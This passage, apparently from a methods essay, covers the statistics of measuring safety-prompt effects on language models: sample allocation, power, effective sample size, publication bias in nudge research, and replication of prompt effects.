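| 8 | 200 | 1 | 3,200 | 4.5 |
| 16 | 20 | 5 | 3,200 | 3.8 |
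| 16 | 100 | 1 | 3,200 | 3.4 |
| 32 | 50 | 1 | 3,200 | 2.8 |

Taking ten times as many samples lowers the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.7, because the term it reduces was already small. Doubling the number of models and halving the original number of samples lowers it to 3.8 without adding trials. With eight models, no number of scenarios or samples can bring it below √18, or about 4.2.

The chance term is 2 in every row with 3,200 responses because it depends only on the total number of responses. So if every response costs the same and adding models and scenarios costs nothing extra, one sample per prompt gives the most precise average.

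New scenarios are rarely free, because someone has to write and check them. If a scenario costs *c*ₛ and a response costs *c*, the best number of samples for a given panel is

*R* = (1/*M*) × √(σ²*c*ₛ / [*c*(τₛ² + τₘₛ²/*M*)])

At $5 per scenario and 5 cents per response, this gives about 6 samples for a panel of eight models and 31 for a single model. The panel needs fewer because the cost of each scenario is spread across all eight models.

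### When repeated samples matter

Repeated samples are much more useful for estimating the effect in one named model. In the example, that estimate has a variance of (64 + 100)/20 + 3,200/200 = 24.2, of which 16 comes from chance variation between repeated samples. Going from 10 samples per scenario to 100 lowers the standard error from 4.9 to 3.1. If the team only cares about those 20 scenarios, the standard error falls from 4.0 to 1.3.

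*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that variation between repeated answers usually exceeded variation due to the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 8 points for a significant result with one answer per question. Averaging many answers per question reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Repetition was the only way to gain precision because the number of questions was fixed.

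Rare events also require many runs. If an agent deletes the wrong files in 1 of 1,000 runs of a scenario, a team has a 1% chance of seeing the problem in ten runs and needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. Showing that a safety prompt halves the rate takes about 47,000 runs per condition (for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level). If the question is about rare failures in general, the team can spread those runs over many scenarios.

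The third use of repeated samples is to measure instability. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, calls two runs a "hard minimum" for this. Each repeat must also be a newly generated response. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran each judgment by a language model three times and at first found almost perfect consistency. However, the service that relayed the requests had been returning stored copies, and 99.8% of the repeats were identical character for character. Logged response identifiers revealed the error.

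Even real repeats can be less informative than they appear. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than the binomial formula predicts, especially for agents. One possible cause is that runs made at the same time share conditions, such as a slow server that makes tools time out. Spreading the repeats over several days would reveal such shared errors.

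A team does not need to repeat every scenario equally often. In Larsen's experiment, most requests received the same label every time, so most repeats did not change the result. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides a budget of outputs between new tasks and repeats of selected ones. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, its median confidence interval was 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling when both methods used 1,100 outputs. In a safety-prompt experiment, a pilot can identify unstable scenarios to repeat more often. Each scenario should still have the same weight in the average, or the estimate will mostly describe the unstable ones.

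### Trading samples for wordings

The formula so far covers one fixed wording. For a conclusion about the instruction in general, the variance also includes the earlier term for differences between wordings, ω²/*W*. If ω is 5 points, testing only one wording adds 25 to the variance of 23.8 and raises the standard error from 4.9 to 7.0.

The team can avoid most of this without collecting more responses by running five wordings twice each, instead of one wording ten times, and keeping the ten control samples. The chance term stays the same, but the wordings now add only 5, and the standard error is 5.4. This calculation leaves out any tendency of particular models to respond differently to particular wordings, which using several wordings would also help to average out.

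### Total evaluation error

The best allocation depends on variances that the team doesn't know in advance. Messing proposes a procedure for estimating them, called total evaluation error, which treats every stage of an evaluation as a possible source of error:

1. Run a small pilot that varies everything that could reasonably differ, such as the test items, the wording and the judge.
2. Fit a mixed model to estimate how much variance each source contributes.
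3. Use these estimates to predict the standard error of designs that nobody has run yet.
4. Choose the design with the smallest predicted error for the budget.

He applied it to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons. Four models answered 36 prompts, giving 141 usable responses, and three language models judged them. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average safety rating. Disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording of their instructions added 12.4%. The average effect of that wording and repeated judgments each accounted for less than 0.5%.

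Messing projects that three wordings and three judges would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one wording and one judge. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. With the same budget, using fewer items and more judges would cut the error by 9%. Most of the 49% reduction therefore comes from a larger budget, although the projections also show where to spend it.

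These results don't transfer directly to safety prompts, because the wordings were instructions to the judge and the repeats were repeated judgments of the same response. The small shares for wording and repeats therefore don't mean that the wording of a safety prompt is unimportant or that the tested models behave consistently. The 43.8% also describes a safety rating rather than a treatment effect, in which much of a judge's general strictness cancels out.

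Disagreement between judges about the size of the prompt's effect doesn't cancel. If that effect has standard deviation λ across judges, using *J* judges adds λ²/*J* to the variance. With λ = 3 points, the standard error in the eight-model example rises from 4.9 to 5.7 with one judge, or to 5.2 with three.

Anand measured a similar disagreement with nine judges and 42 systems, each a combination of a model and a prompt setup. With one judge and 30 questions, two systems had to differ by 0.58 to 1.24 points on a five-point scale before the difference was reliable, depending on the question set. With unlimited questions, these thresholds would still have been 0.40 to 1.09 points. The panel included a deliberately weak judge, and six current judges agreed more closely. Having judges choose the better of two responses almost eliminated the disagreement, but a system won 8.6 percentage points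 more often when its response came first.

### Why published shares disagree

Published estimates of how much wording matters range from almost nothing to half of all variation. Two experiments from 2026 illustrate the range.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from well-known benchmarks without changing the correct answers, by adding typos, stray punctuation or personas, or by paraphrasing them. For each model, it split the variation in correctness into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Haase and colleagues (January 2026) split the scores from their bottle task by prompt, model and repetition.

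| Experiment | Outcome | Wording or prompt | Model | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haase and colleagues | Originality of ideas | 36% | 41% | 11% |
| Haase and colleagues | Number of ideas | 4% | 51% | 34% |
| Romanou and colleagues, most open-weight models | Correct answers | About half, including repetition | Analysed separately | Not separated |
| Romanou and colleagues, commercial models | Correct answers | Over 25%, including repetition | Analysed separately | Not separated |

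The rest of the variation comes from interactions between model and prompt in the bottle task, and from question difficulty in Brittlebench.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts. The 36% for originality comes from prompts that asked for different things, such as one that told the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Four minor changes, including a paraphrase and added typos, had no significant effect on originality. In Brittlebench, paraphrases did little harm to open-weight models' scores, while typos and similar changes to words lowered them by 7 to 9 points in the worst case. Messing gives a more extreme example from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Differences among four wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before the answer. Including that wording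 and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

How much wording and chance contribute to the variation also depends on the task and the outcome measured. In Brittlebench, wording accounted for over half of the variation on MMLU but less on TruthfulQA, where the same questions tended to be hard in every version. In the bottle task, the prompts had little effect on the number of ideas, partly because none of them asked for a particular number. The originality score was an average over about 48 ideas per response, which cancelled out much of the chance variation, whereas a safety label is a single yes or no with no such averaging.

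Romanou and colleagues also ran each version of a question only once, and they acknowledge that their figure for wording is an upper limit because it includes chance variation. The overstatement could be large. If a model's chance of answering correctly were spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions, and wording had no effect, this method would still attribute two thirds of the variation to wording. The overstatement is probably much smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which they ran at temperature zero.

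Finally, the bottle-task and Brittlebench shares describe the variance of single responses, while Messing's describe the variance of averages. In the eight-model example, the difference between one treated and one control response has a variance of 144 + 64 + 100 + 3,200 = 3,508. Chance accounts for 91% of this and differences between models for 4%. When the difference is averaged over the whole experiment, chance accounts for 8% of the variance and differences between models for 76%. A team that looked only at the single-response shares would add more repeated samples when it needs more models.

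### Power and the minimum detectable effect

The power of an experiment is the probability that it will find a statistically significant result if the true effect has a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect for which the power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%. A team should calculate the minimum detectable effect before collecting data, because a nonsignificant result means little if the experiment could only have detected a very large effect.

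Miller provides a formula for two conditions tested on the same questions. For one AI model with and without a safety prompt, the required number of scenarios is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (τ² + 2σ²/*R*) / δ²

where δ is the effect to detect and τ² is the variance of the true effect between scenarios. The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a named model in the running example, τ² is 164. With ten samples per prompt, detecting an effect of 10 points takes 38 scenarios, and detecting one of 5 points takes 152. Halving the effect quadruples the number of scenarios.

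Solving the formula for δ gives the minimum detectable effect. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, taking ten samples per question instead of one lowers this effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

The formula omits differences between models, so it is too optimistic for claims about models in general. With eight models, the 3,200-response experiment could detect an average effect of about 16 points or more. Spreading the same number of responses over 16 models would lower this minimum to about 11 points. With 20 scenarios and five samples per prompt, detecting a 10-point effect would take about 22 models. These figures use the *t* distribution, as do the earlier intervals for small panels.

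The formula can also help readers judge published results. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) divides the number of questions in a test by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. A ratio below 1 means the gap is unresolved. The ratio was below 1 for 11 of 40 comparisons on one public leaderboard and for 4 of 9 comparisons between neighbouring models on another.

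A significant result can still be unresolved. In one comparison, two models differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a *p*-value of 0.049, but the ratio was only about one half. Kotawala notes that the ratio contains no more information than the *p*-value, since both come from the same test statistic. The ratio is also a poor planning tool if the team calculates it from the effect seen in a small pilot, because that effect may be large by chance. The team should plan around the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

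Kotawala also warns about a mistake that common power calculators make easy. Some users calculate the sample size per group for two separate samples, then multiply it by one minus the correlation between the paired results. This counts the variance of only one group. With accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, it gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028. Kotawala wrongly describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but it uses the variance of the paired differences.

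### Power by simulation

No simple formula covers an experiment with random slopes, several wordings and many scenarios that never fail. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) recommends simulation for data of this kind and attributes the same advice to NIST. A team would proceed as follows:

1. Choose values for the average effect and for every variance, based on a pilot.
2. Generate a complete set of artificial results with the planned numbers of models, scenarios, wordings and samples.
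3. Analyse them with exactly the method planned for the real data.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and count how often the result is significant.

Setting the average effect to zero in step 1 checks the false-positive rate, which should be about 5%. The team should also try several values of τ, since a small pilot estimates it poorly and a single value could make a poor design look adequate.

A power simulation must match the design of the real experiment. An earlier version of the *AgentFairBench* analysis simulated one run per test case, although the experiment had used two or three, and this made the design look about half as good as it was. In the corrected simulation, the power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation was 97% with either 50 matched sets of cases run twice or 36 sets run three times. *AgentFairBench* recommends the second option because the third run also improves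 the estimate of the noise.

Simulation can also show which null results to ignore. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) ran its statistical test on simulated data and found that the test could not have detected some effects anywhere in the simulated range. A null result for one of those effects is not evidence that the effect is absent.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. For *n* observations in groups of *m*, the formula used earlier for families of models gives *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. Even a small correlation matters when groups are large. *AMEL* (2026), an experiment on whether earlier messages bias a model's judgments, had 8,387 bias scores from 63 test items, or about 133 per item. The correlation within items was only 0.066, but it reduced the effective sample size to about 870.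 For one pair of models, Kotawala found that correlations within school subjects raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621, more than the test contained.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, provide a good example of nested data. They altered the internal activity of language models and counted unsafe tool calls. Each condition had 800 responses, from 40 scenarios in five languages with four random seeds. The scenarios belonged to only 19 families of closely related requests.

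The researchers therefore calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole families. One alteration raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe calls by 19.7 points, with an interval from 7.5 to 34.5. Treating the 788 usable pairs of responses as independent would have given an interval from about 15 to 24. Judging by the width of the published interval, the 788 pairs gave about as much information as 90 independent pairs. That is more than the number of families, 19, because scenarios in the same family don't behave identically.

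The number of families, 19, limits how precise a conclusion about new kinds of request can be, so another 800 responses to the same scenarios would add little. Each extra response would count as a full observation only if the conclusion were about those 40 scenarios.

The eight-model example has 1,600 pairs of treated and control responses. Applying the same calculation, we divide the variance of a single pair, 3,508, by the variance of the average, 23.8, and get an effective sample size of about 147 pairs. Collecting ten times as many samples would raise the number of pairs to 16,000 and the effective sample size to 159. Using sixteen models with five samples each would raise the effective sample size to 242 with the same total number of responses as the original design.

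## What does the dispute over nudge effects show about averages?

The calculations so far assume that a team reports every result it gets. Anyone averaging many teams' published results can't assume this, because striking results are published more often than null ones. Behavioural scientists have argued since 2022 about how much this publication bias distorts the evidence on nudges. A nudge changes how people encounter a choice, but leaves all the options open and hardly alters the financial incentives. Typical nudges include reminders, simpler letters, comparisons with neighbours' behaviour, and defaults, which take effect unless a person opts out. Like safety prompts, nudges are easy to add and work much better in some cases than in others.

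### From 0.43 to almost zero

Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of *d* = 0.43. An earlier version of the abstract, which *How effective is nudging? #2* quotes, gave 0.45. Cohen's *d* puts different outcomes on one scale:

*d* = (treatment average − control average) / standard deviation

If the outcome is normally distributed, *d* = 0.43 means that the average person who receives a nudge scores higher than 67% of the control group. For a yes-or-no outcome, a common conversion multiplies *d* by 1.81 to get a log-odds difference, so an effect of 0.43 would raise a rate of 50% to 69%.

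In July 2022 the same journal published three letters that reanalysed the data. Two of them corrected the average for publication bias: *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) and *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022).

| Analysis | Method | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
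| Mertens and colleagues | No correction | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Correction that assumes moderate bias | 0.31 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Correction that assumes severe bias | 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues | Robust Bayesian meta-analysis | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | The same, with only the most precise estimate from each study | 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | Selection model | −0.01 |
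| Szaszi and colleagues | Only studies with adequate power | 0.07 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | Trim and fill, which adds mirror images of studies that seem to be missing | 0.08 |

At *d* = 0.04, a rate of 50% would rise to only about 52%. But the title of Maier and colleagues' letter is stronger than their results. They used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the main analysis, the data were about equally likely with and without an average effect. When they used only the most precise estimates, the data were about three times as likely with an effect as without one. They found strong evidence against an average effect only for some groups, such as nudges that provide information. They also found signs of heterogeneity in every group except financial decisions, and acknowledged that some nudges might work.

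Szaszi and colleagues emphasize the variation in effects over the average. Under the severe-bias correction, 95% of the effects would lie within 1.00 of the average of 0.08, which implies a τ of about 0.51. They add that publication bias could explain much of this spread.

In the third letter, *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (2022), Bakdash and Marusich questioned whether the average represents the data. In four of the six subject areas, the published effects stop abruptly at or just below zero, and most areas have a long tail of large positive effects. Bakdash and Marusich take the cut-off as a sign that unfavourable results are missing. They also show that 63% of the effects fall below the reported average. This is weaker evidence of bias, since most values lie below the mean in a distribution with a long right tail, but it does show that the average effect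 in this literature is not typical.

### How the corrections work

Suppose 1,000 teams test a nudge that has no effect, and each estimate of *d* has a standard error of 0.2. By chance, about 25 teams get a significant positive result, and their estimates average 0.47. If journals publish all 25 but only a tenth of the other 975, the literature will contain those 25 and about 98 others. The average published effect will be 0.09 instead of zero.

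A selection model estimates how much likelier some results are to be published than others. It assumes that the published estimates follow

density of a published estimate *y* ∝ ω(*p*) × Normal(*y*; μ, τ² + standard error²)

where μ is the true average and ω(*p*) is the relative chance of publication for a result with that *p*-value (unrelated to the ω used earlier for wordings). In the example, there are far fewer results below the significance threshold than a normal distribution would produce. The model would estimate their relative chance of publication at about 0.1 and in effect count each of them ten times, which brings the average back to zero.

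Another method, the precision-effect test (PET), uses the relationship between effect size and standard error:

published effect = μ + *b* × standard error

With a standard error of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the same selection would produce an average of 0.02. A straight line through the two averages reaches zero at a standard error of zero, so PET also recovers the true effect of zero. A variant called PEESE uses the squared standard error and works better when there is a real effect.

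Researchers rarely know which method suits their data, and the choice can determine the conclusion. In *Robust Bayesian meta-analysis*, Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022) therefore average over 36 models. Each model combines an average effect or none, heterogeneity or none, and one of nine descriptions of publication bias: no bias, six kinds of selection, PET and PEESE. Models that predict the data better get more weight. Half of the models fix the average effect at zero, so the combined estimate moves towards zero when those models predict well.

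Bartoš and colleagues tested the method on 15 topics for which other researchers had run large replications that journals had agreed to publish whatever the result. Overall, the uncorrected averages were 2.6 times as large as the replication results, and the corrected averages were 1.16 times as large. For 12 of the 15 topics, however, the method was inconclusive about whether there was an effect, by a strict standard of evidence. *Meta-analyses in psychology often overestimate evidence for and size of effects* notes that the method often corrects more strongly than others.

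All of these corrections depend on assumptions that can't be fully checked from the published results. The selection models assume that publication depends on the *p*-value and not on effect size. PET and PEESE assume that small studies report larger effects because of bias. But a nudge delivered in person may be stronger and too expensive to test on many people, in which case the larger effects in small studies would be real. PET and PEESE are also unreliable when τ is 0.5 or more, which is about the value Szaszi and colleagues reported under severe bias.

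### Averages over unlike interventions

In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their blog Data Colada, Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022) object to both the original average and the corrected ones. They looked up the most extreme effects on food choice in the data. The highest, *d* = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when it served them 50% more. The lowest, *d* = −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section, which made people less likely to choose them. The average of the two is 1.42, and it's hard to think of a decision it would help with.

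Even the signs of the effects are partly arbitrary. The menu researchers expected a separate section to put people off, so their result could have counted as a success. The researcher who ran the pasta study told the bloggers, "There was no nudging involved in the study."

Simmons and colleagues distinguish a meaningless average from an average of values that vary a lot. If one structure is two storeys high, another is two metres high and a third is twice the height of Taylor Swift, their average height is "2" with no variation, but that number is meaningless because the units differ. The heights of Taylor Swift's relatives, all measured in inches, vary but have a meaningful average.

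Maier's group replied in a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles that they had used the same studies as the original meta-analysis in order to test its conclusion. They agreed that the nudges were very different, and said that with hindsight they would have put "No Overall Evidence" in their title. But they defended pooling on the grounds that it measures the heterogeneity, gives the expected effect of a nudge picked at random, and improves the estimates for individual studies through shrinkage.

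Their example of shrinkage is a study that sent teenagers text messages about going to bed on time. The messages had no significant effect in the whole sample, but *d* was 1.18 among the 20 white participants, and only that subgroup's result went into the meta-analysis. An estimate from 20 people has a standard error of about 0.5. The group's corrected figures for this category of nudge are an average of 0.005 and a τ of 0.117, so the study's own result gets a weight of

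0.117² / (0.117² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.05

and the estimate falls to 0.07.

A *d* of 1.18 from 20 people is doubtful, but how far to shrink it depends on which studies it should be compared with. Shrinking it towards other trials of sleep reminders would be easy to defend, but shrinking it towards all reminders and commitment devices assumes that nothing known in advance sets this intervention apart. Simmons and colleagues make a similar point about finance, where the corrected average was zero with no sign of heterogeneity. Taken literally, that result means that defaulting drivers into a type of car insurance has the same zero effect as reminding borrowers of a promise to repay.

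For safety prompts, the objection matters little within one well-designed experiment. When every model gets the same text, scenarios and judge, the effects are in the same units and differ only in size and direction. The objection matters much more for a review that averages refusals of dangerous requests, sycophantic answers and forbidden tool calls. As with the menu, the reviewers would sometimes have to choose which direction counts as positive, because more refusals are good for harmful requests and bad for harmless ones.

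Converting every effect to *d* would make this worse. The pasta effect was so large partly because everyone who finished the dish got the same score, which shrank the standard deviation. The effect was about 0.80 when measured by calories in the whole meal. Unsafe-response rates near 0% or 100% would also have small standard deviations. Using the control group's standard deviation, a fall of 10 percentage points is a *d* of 0.2 if the rate starts at 50% and 1.0 if it starts at 99%.

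### An average of zero with and without variation

In *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a September 2026 post on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues that a corrected average near zero doesn't show that nudges fail, because the same models estimate wide variation around it. He writes that neither correction letter reported the heterogeneity its models produced. That is a little unfair to Szaszi and colleagues, who gave the range of ±1.00, although they took it from the original authors' analysis. Maier and colleagues reported in their letter that heterogeneity existed, but they gave its size, a τ of 0.32, only in the later reply.

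Schimmack's second and more important argument is that the average near zero follows partly from assuming that effects are normally distributed. The published effects look like the right half of a bell curve, with 91% of them positive. A model that assumes a normal distribution centres the curve near zero, which implies that most of the left half was never published. But the same data would appear if nearly all nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones, and hardly any results were missing. The published effects alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is true.

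Another set of nudge trials supports his doubts about that assumption. In *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) found that a single normal distribution fitted those trials far worse than a mixture of two or three.

Schimmack also calculates the average of only the positive true effects. It is 0.26 under robust Bayesian meta-analysis and 0.44 under the selection model, close to the original 0.43. These figures don't show that nudges help on average, because the positive effects can have a high average even when the overall average is zero. For example, if true effects are normally distributed with an average of zero and a τ of 0.5, the positive half averages 0.40 and the negative half averages −0.40. Wider variation raises the positive average, even if half of all nudges do harm. A government that can't tell in advance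 which nudges will help will get the overall average.

Two newer analyses show how much depends on τ. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 effects from 91 field studies of interventions such as information campaigns and comparisons with neighbours. The average benefit fell from *d* = 0.093 to 0.000 after correction, and the data were 63.5 times as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 838 effects from 269 meta-analyses, including some of financial incentives. Its average fell from 0.173 to 0.063.

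In this table, the last two columns assume that the true effects follow a normal distribution with the corrected average and τ.

| Source | Corrected average | τ | Effects above 0.3 | Effects in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.32 | 21% | 45% |
| Szaszi and colleagues, severe bias | 0.08 | 0.51 | 33% | 44% |
| Kaiser and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.13 | 3% | 31% |
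| Hardaker and colleagues | 0.00 | 0.04 | Almost none | 50% |

The averages are all close to zero but support different conclusions. In the climate data, nearly every effect would lie within 0.08 of zero, so the average describes almost all of the interventions well. In the first two rows, many nudges would have sizeable positive or negative effects. Kaiser and colleagues' τ probably understates the variation between single interventions, because each of their effects is an average over several trials. The correction increases the apparent risk of harm. Based on the uncorrected data, *How well do nudges work* estimates that about 15% of interventions may backfire.

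The climate result is also less certain than its Bayes factor suggests. Almost all of the weight went to PET, which treats the larger effects in small studies as bias. When Hardaker and colleagues used only selection models, without PET and PEESE, the average benefit was 0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive. For the 11 effects classed as nudges, the corrected benefit was 0.169, and the evidence was again inconclusive.

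The climate analysis used a newer version of the method that allows for several effects from one study, described in *Robust Bayesian multilevel meta-analysis* (Bartoš, Maier and Wagenmakers, 2026). This version assumes that selection acts on single estimates. That assumption is wrong if journals accept or reject whole studies, but the new version still did better in simulations than one that ignored which effects came from the same study.

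### Academic trials and government trials

A more direct way to measure publication bias is to compare trials in journals with all the trials an organisation ran, published or not. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020; journal version 2022) used the complete records of two American "nudge units", which test behavioural interventions for federal agencies and city governments, usually by letter or email. It compared 126 of the units' trials with 26 trials from academic journals.

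| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges | 74 | 243 |
| Median participants per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median minimum detectable effect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | +8.7 points | +1.4 points |

The effects are increases in the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged, such as getting vaccinated. Both samples exclude changes to default options, which tend to have larger effects.

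The academic results show clear signs of selective publication. More than four times as many academic trials had a best result just above the significance threshold as just below it, while the nudge units' trials showed no such imbalance. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials without a significant result were a tenth as likely to be published as those with one. Correcting for this lowers the academic average to 3.2 points, which closes about three quarters of the 7.3-point gap between the academic and nudge-unit averages. But the corrected average has a standard error of 1.9 points, so selection could account for anything from a quarter of the gap to all of it.

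The main rival explanation is that the nudges themselves differed. Academic trials more often used personal contact, for example, and measured results sooner. Adjusting for such features, but not for statistical power, explains two thirds of the gap. The data can't fully separate the two explanations, because trials with personal contact also tend to be small. The working paper's abstract states that publication bias and low power "can account for the full difference". The researchers gave a fairer summary in a later comment, where they attributed the gap "largely" to publication bias, along with differences in the studies.

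Some of the gap comes from bad data. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, checked the largest academic effects. The top three, from 43 to 51 points, came from one paper about messages that encouraged shoppers to buy organic bananas. It used the previous week's sales as its control instead of assigning shoppers at random. Removing that paper lowers the academic average from 8.7 to 6.4 points. Another large effect should have been 5 points instead of 27. DellaVigna and Linos then checked the top half of the effects and found only one more doubtful study, so the errors were concentrated among the largest effects.

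A complete record of trials doesn't guarantee complete reporting within each trial. Maier and colleagues (2024) found that models with selective reporting fitted the nudge units' results better than models without it, mainly because there were fewer negative results than expected. They call this evidence suggestive, not conclusive. They also compared 32 of the federal unit's analysis plans with its final reports. Twenty-eight of the plans did not specify a sample size, and 14 of the 22 reports with planned robustness checks omitted the results of those checks.

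### Missing models and missing variety

Safety-prompt experiments can avoid much of this trouble. A nudge trial can take months and needs a host organisation, so nobody can test every nudge on every population. But a team with eight models and 100 scenarios can run every combination in a few days and publish all the results, including the failures. The GAP study did this for about $120. Readers who have the full results don't need a statistical correction for missing models.

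Researchers may still be tempted to leave out some results. In the earlier example with eight models, only four improved significantly. A paper that reported only those four would give an average of −18.75 points instead of −9 and leave out both models that got worse.

Developers can also use heterogeneity in a way governments usually can't, because they can test a prompt on their own model before relying on it. Suppose a prompt's effects have an average of zero across models and a τ of 12 points. Adding it to every model would leave the average unsafe rate unchanged, but adding it only where an accurate test shows a benefit would lower that average by about 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 points, counting the models that go without it as zero. Schimmack's average of the positive effects is relevant here because a developer can find out whether the prompt helps its model.

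Predicting which models will benefit would be better still. Bryan, Tipton and Yeager called in 2021 for a "heterogeneity revolution" in behavioural science. According to *Individual Responses versus Aggregate Group-Level Results*, they blame failed replications on researchers' neglect of real differences in treatment effects and want these differences studied systematically. This work has barely begun for nudges. A review by Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues finds little published evidence on how well nudges generalise.

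To study heterogeneity, researchers need samples that vary in whatever might change the effect. Suppose a safety prompt might work differently in models that reason before answering. Suppose also that true effects within each group vary with a τ of 4.7 points, and that each model's estimated effect has a standard error of 4 points. The estimated difference between the groups then has a standard error of 6.6 points with seven reasoning models and one other, but 4.4 points with four of each and the same number of trials.

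A team could also misuse this approach by searching for a group that did better and using it to explain away a disappointing average. The sleep study had a null result overall but a large effect in 20 people, which is another reason to name possible predictors in advance.

### Prompts selected before publication

The comparison with nudges is least reassuring about the choice of prompt. Writing another prompt takes a minute and testing it may cost a few dollars, so a team can try dozens and publish the best. The final table may include every model but omit 49 discarded prompts.

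Suppose a team tries 50 prompts on one model. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each estimate has a standard error of 4, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(5² + 4²) = 6.4. The best of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt will look about 14.4 points better than the average prompt. The share of this lead that is real is

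5² / (5² + 4²) = 0.61

or 8.8 points. The other 5.6 points are luck and would disappear in a new test.

Selection therefore does some good as well as harm. DellaVigna and Linos make the same point about nudges: selective publication favours lucky results, but it also draws attention to ideas that work. The winning prompt is probably better than most of the others, but the team has to measure its effect again on new scenarios, as with the choice of wording.

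Corrections for publication bias would be a poor substitute for a record of every prompt a team tried, which is the only dependable remedy. They detect a shortage of nonsignificant results, or larger effects in smaller studies. Academic nudge trials show these patterns because they are often small. But a team testing prompts can collect thousands of responses for each one, which makes even a modest effect significant. The team then chooses prompts by effect size, which the selection models assume plays no part in selection. A literature made up entirely of winning prompts could therefore pass all of these tests.

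Retesting on new scenarios with the same model also leaves one kind of selection uncorrected, because a prompt may have won partly by suiting the model the team developed it on. If half of the true variance between the 50 prompts is specific to that model, only about 4.4 of the 14.4 points would carry over to another model. The first model in a published table may therefore show a larger effect than the rest simply because the team tuned the prompt on it, and a fair estimate for other models has to exclude that model's result.

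## Do reported prompt effects replicate on other and newer models?

Researchers can check a published prompt effect by rerunning the experiment on the same model, testing other models from the same period, or testing later models. A failure to replicate means something different in each case.

| Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Same model, same scenarios | The first result came from luck, selection or an error, or the rerun differs in some undocumented detail |
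| Other models of the same date | The effect depends on the model, and the original claim was too broad |
| Later models | The effect was real but has faded |

The last two interpretations are justified only if the effect also replicates when the experiment is rerun on the original model. Otherwise, an effect that never existed looks the same as one that has faded.

Each new estimate should be compared with the old one as well as with zero. Suppose a safety prompt changed the unsafe rate by −9 points in the first experiment and by −2 in the rerun, each with a standard error of 4. Only the first result is statistically significant. But the 7-point difference between them has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or 5.7, so chance could easily explain it.

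### Five prompting techniques in 2024

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models*, tested five techniques that earlier papers had reported to change how well models reason. They told the model to think step by step, gave it an expert role, added an emotional appeal such as "This is very important to my career", repeated the question, or described the user as very educated or very uneducated. They tested the last technique because an earlier paper had suggested that models give worse answers to uneducated users.

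The team tested six models of the time, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus, on 750 reasoning questions that it had checked by hand. Four of the techniques changed average accuracy by no more than about 1 percentage point. Repeating the question significantly helped the two Llama 3 models but improved the other four by at most 2 points. Those four included GPT-3.5, for which the original paper had reported a benefit. Even the GPT-3.5 test was not a strict rerun, because the questions were new.

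A non-significant result for a single model and question set is weak evidence that an effect is absent. Step-by-step instructions raised Llama 3-70B's accuracy on one set of 150 questions by 8.67 points, with a *p*-value of 0.14. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to +19 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a very large one.

The published statistics also suggest that the team used a test for two independent groups, although each model answered the same questions under both prompts. A gain of 8.67 points means 13 more correct answers. If 22 answers had changed from wrong to right and 9 from right to wrong, which gives that same gain, a paired test would have produced a *p*-value of 0.03. Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within a range of effects too small to matter.

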